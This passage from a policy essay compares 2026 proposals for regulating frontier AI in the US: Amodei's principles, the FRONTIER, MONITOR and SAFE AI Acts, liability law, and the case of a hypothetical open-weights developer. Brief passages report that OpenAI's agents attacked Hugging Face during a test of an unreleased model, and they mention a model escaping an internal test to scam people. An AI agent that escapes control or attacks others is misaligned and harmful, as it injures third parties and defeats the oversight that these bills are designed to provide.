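In June 2026, a month before Hassabis's essay, Dario Amodei proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He argues that frontier models resemble aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Models above a computing threshold would face compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A public agency or licensed private bodies could run the tests. The law would have to guard against political favouritism, and the government could then block a model only over those four risks. That limit would have been useful in February, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing certain military work.

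On 30 November he followed this with five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Hot Air both summarise:

1. Developers assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
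3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. Developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, and blocks any model that crosses a threshold without the safeguards.

The fifth principle would give the government far more power than the draft bill Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting in October, which let no one halt a model unless disaster was imminent. But that draft guarded better against abuse. It required a court order, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that every federal agency except the Commerce Department would have lost the power to act. Outside evaluators would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk. CNA's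 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could have paid those evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition wouldn't have stopped a developer from rehiring a lenient evaluator.

Hot Air accuses Anthropic of wanting to put its own associates in charge of auditing its competitors. It also objects that the draft bill defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, when today's leading models take about 10²⁷. Those figures are right, but according to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill also requires the developer to have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The rules would therefore cover some challengers well behind the leaders, but not a typical start-up.

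thezvi has a different complaint. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a duty to test changes little unless failing has consequences.

OpenAI claimed in its own framework, published in June, that CAISI has the core expertise for a federal regulator, and Thomas agrees. But expertise hasn't protected CAISI from politics. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned in July after about three months. In September OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

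### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan revised it in November without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. All three bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

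| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | The body | The body, with government laboratories | Nobody at first; later the body, if the tests become compulsory |
| Anthropic's October draft | Developers write safety plans | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Amodei's five principles | A public agency | Public agencies or licensed private bodies | The agency |
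| FRONTIER Act | Developers write safety frameworks | Licensed private bodies | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on the companies. Its rules get stricter as developers get larger, and the strictest apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate. Amuse on X worries that a shortage of assessors could act as a ban, because nobody can release a model while waiting for one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, check the assessor market every year.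 Since only the largest developers need these assessors, a shortage would hurt incumbents first.

In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The company could then seek administrative review and, within limits, go to court.

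In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other signatories, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wanted the government to write the safety standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act meets this demand. It is also the only bill that would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models improve.

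The SAFE AI Act would probably be the hardest of these designs for the industry to capture, because public officials would write the rules, run the tests and make the decision. For the same reason, it would be the most dangerous under an administration with a grudge. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and reserves the emergency power for "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take 18 months. This order should be closer to the reverse, because an emergency power without a published standard caused the trouble in June.

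*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can then pass a bill more easily than before, but President Trump can still veto it.

### Could the courts do the job instead?

Under liability law, a company pays for the harm it causes, and the threat of paying should make it careful. This has advantages over a regulator, since developers don't have to wait for permission and the penalty grows with the damage. Liability law is also hard to capture because many different judges and juries make the decisions, and they mostly hear cases about other things.

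Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes relying on existing liability law for the next few years and requiring large developers to publish how they handle severe risks. It argues that detailed government rules would probably cause more problems than they solved. However, *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, also from Hyperdimensional, would not hold developers liable for everything customers do with a model. America has usually protected railways, telephone networks and electricity companies from liability for their users' misconduct. It would still hold a developer liable for its own carelessness, for instance if a model escaped during an internal test and began scamming people. Hyperdimensional called that scenario outlandish, but OpenAI's agents have since done something similar.

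Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent accidents that would do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and halves a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. On average it prevents $5 million of harm, so it is worth buying. A company worth $1 trillion would buy it, since it would have to pay for all the harm if the accident happened. But a company worth $200 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $1 million on average, and it would do better to take the risk.

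Even a rich company has less reason to take precautions when harm is hard to trace. If victims could trace only one accident in ten to the right model, the precaution would save the trillion-dollar company only $500,000 on average, so that company wouldn't buy it either. Open weights make tracing particularly difficult, because criminals can alter a model and run it on their own machines. Congress could require small developers to carry insurance against large accidents, but that would shut out start-ups that couldn't afford the premium.

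California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, will test liability under fairly easy conditions. Everybody knows whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI can afford to pay. The state still has to persuade a court that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. If it wins, developers will have a good reason to test their agents more carefully. We would learn much less from a win about how liability would work after a biological attack with an altered copy of an open model.

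Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, he writes that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. This is also a useful defence against capture, because a company that talked a regulator into weak rules could still face lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act similarly makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

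### Should the rules apply to model makers or to users?

The simplest version of the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows why weak rules can backfire if they cover only the companies that adapt an AI system. A creator builds a general-purpose model to safety level β₀. An adapter then turns it into a product and raises the safety level to β₁. Their profits are:

creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

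adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety in the final product, δ is the creator's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so the second unit of safety costs more than the first.

For example, if r is 2, the companies share revenue equally, and both cost terms are 1, then each company earns $1 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the number of units it adds.

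| Rule | Creator adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Adapter must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.80 | $0.16 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and adapter 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $0.84 | $0.84 |

Under the second rule, the creator stops spending on safety because it knows the adapter must reach 0.8 anyway. That minimum is lower than the safety level the companies would have chosen without a rule, so the final product becomes less safe. The third rule makes both companies do more for safety. It also makes both richer, because each can count on the other's contribution, which neither could convincingly promise without a rule.

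This depends on strong assumptions. Customers must be willing to pay more for safer products, which is doubtful when the victims would be strangers. The regulator must be able to measure safety, and everyone must obey it. In this version, adapters can only make a model safer, but in practice someone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards.

Larch would also behave differently from the creator in the table, because it gives its model away and earns nothing from other companies' products. With a revenue share of zero, it wouldn't add any safety, so a rule for adapters couldn't reduce its effort. Only a rule for Larch itself could make it do more. The FRONTIER Act has duties for both kinds of company. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers of frontier models would have the heaviest duties and businesses that only use other companies'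 AI tools would have the lightest.

### What happens to Larch

We can now follow Larch through each design. It would like to publish its weights next month.

| Design | Does it cover Larch? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | Yes, if the model meets the capability benchmarks | Larch can skip the test at first; it can't once the test is compulsory |
| Thomas's version | Not as a member, since the model is below 10²⁶ operations | American companies can't deploy the model until it passes a publicly funded test |
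| Anthropic's framework | No, because Larch earns and spends too little | Larch publishes |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, if the agency applies its capability thresholds to small developers | The agency blocks the model |
| FRONTIER Act | No, since the model is below 10²⁶ operations | Larch publishes |
| MONITOR Act | Only if the model counts as advanced | Larch needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Only if the model counts as frontier | Government evaluators test it, and the commerce secretary can block it |
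| Liability alone | Yes, but only after an attack | Larch publishes, and goes bankrupt if victims trace the attack to it |

The designs most lenient toward small developers let Larch publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Thomas's version would keep the model off American companies' servers but might not stop anyone from downloading it. But designs that would catch the danger could ruin Larch, which has no income from closed models to support it while it looks for a solution.

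Public money can pay for Larch's tests, but it can't make the model safe to publish. Larch would have to keep the weights private and sell access, or remove the dangerous material from its training data and train a new model. Either might cost more than Larch earns in a year. Safety and open entry conflict here, and safety should take priority because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A government could reduce the cost of retraining by lending Larch computing power.

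Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a much worse way to catch Larch. Under Representative Jayapal's framework, every AI company would need a public charter, and those worth more than $1 billion would need approval from Congress. This would burden thousands of harmless start-ups and give the largest developers a strong reason to spend heavily on elections.

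### Keeping the market open

Most of the conflict disappears for companies whose models aren't dangerous, provided the threshold separates them from Larch. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it goes out of date. Revenue shows who can afford a fee, but Hyperdimensional points out that a revenue threshold misses Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. A threshold for research spending would cover that company but not Larch. Only a capability threshold would cover both, and somebody has to test a model to find out whether it crosses one.

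Lawmakers could require a short, publicly funded test for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The result would determine which safety duties applied, and the developer's revenue would determine only how much it paid. The number of tests looks manageable, since CSIS counted fewer than 20 models above that threshold in May and CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments by the spring. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will appear below the threshold, so the regulator would need the power to lower it or to add a model by name. Thomas is right that this power should belong to the supervising agency, since incumbents would be tempted to set the threshold to suit themselves.

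Lawmakers can also get the definition of an incident wrong. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack that prompted it.

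A start-up also needs a quick answer. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for the agency, a designated court for appeals, and in some cases permission to release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Releasing a model during an appeal works if the model is closed, because the developer can withdraw it after losing. For open weights, the agency should be able to ask a judge for more time if it can show evidence of danger. An emergency order should lapse unless a judge confirms it within days, because the whole dispute in June lasted less than three weeks.

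Staff who move between companies and the regulator create a harder problem. Thomas would borrow technical experts from AI companies to help draft rules. Nguyen and colleagues would rather make evaluation a separate profession, with stable careers and strict rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't treat it as a step towards a job at a frontier company. A regulator probably needs some borrowed experts for now. It could let them explain how a model works but bar them from voting on rules or judging their former employer. Senior officials should wait a year or two before joining a company they regulated. An outright ban on hiring former company employees would exclude too many people who understand the technology, as CAISI's loss of its director suggests.

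A body that brings competitors together to write rules would also need some protection from antitrust law. Thomas thinks the president could start one immediately under the Defense Production Act, and says companies that joined early would have an advantage in setting norms likely to last. He presents this advantage as an incentive, but it is also what critics of gatekeeping fear. The protection should therefore cover only discussions of safety tests and incidents, with a public official present, and exclude prices and release dates. It should also expire unless smaller developers get a vote.

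Stricter state laws are a last defence if companies capture the federal regulator. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's revision would override only state rules that are weaker than the federal ones. The other two bills and Amodei's November essay also allow stricter state laws. This burdens small developers, who may have to follow several sets of rules. States could reduce the burden by accepting the federal test results and adding requirements only where they found a gap.

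The federal government can pressure states even without a federal law. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, and then died in the Senate.
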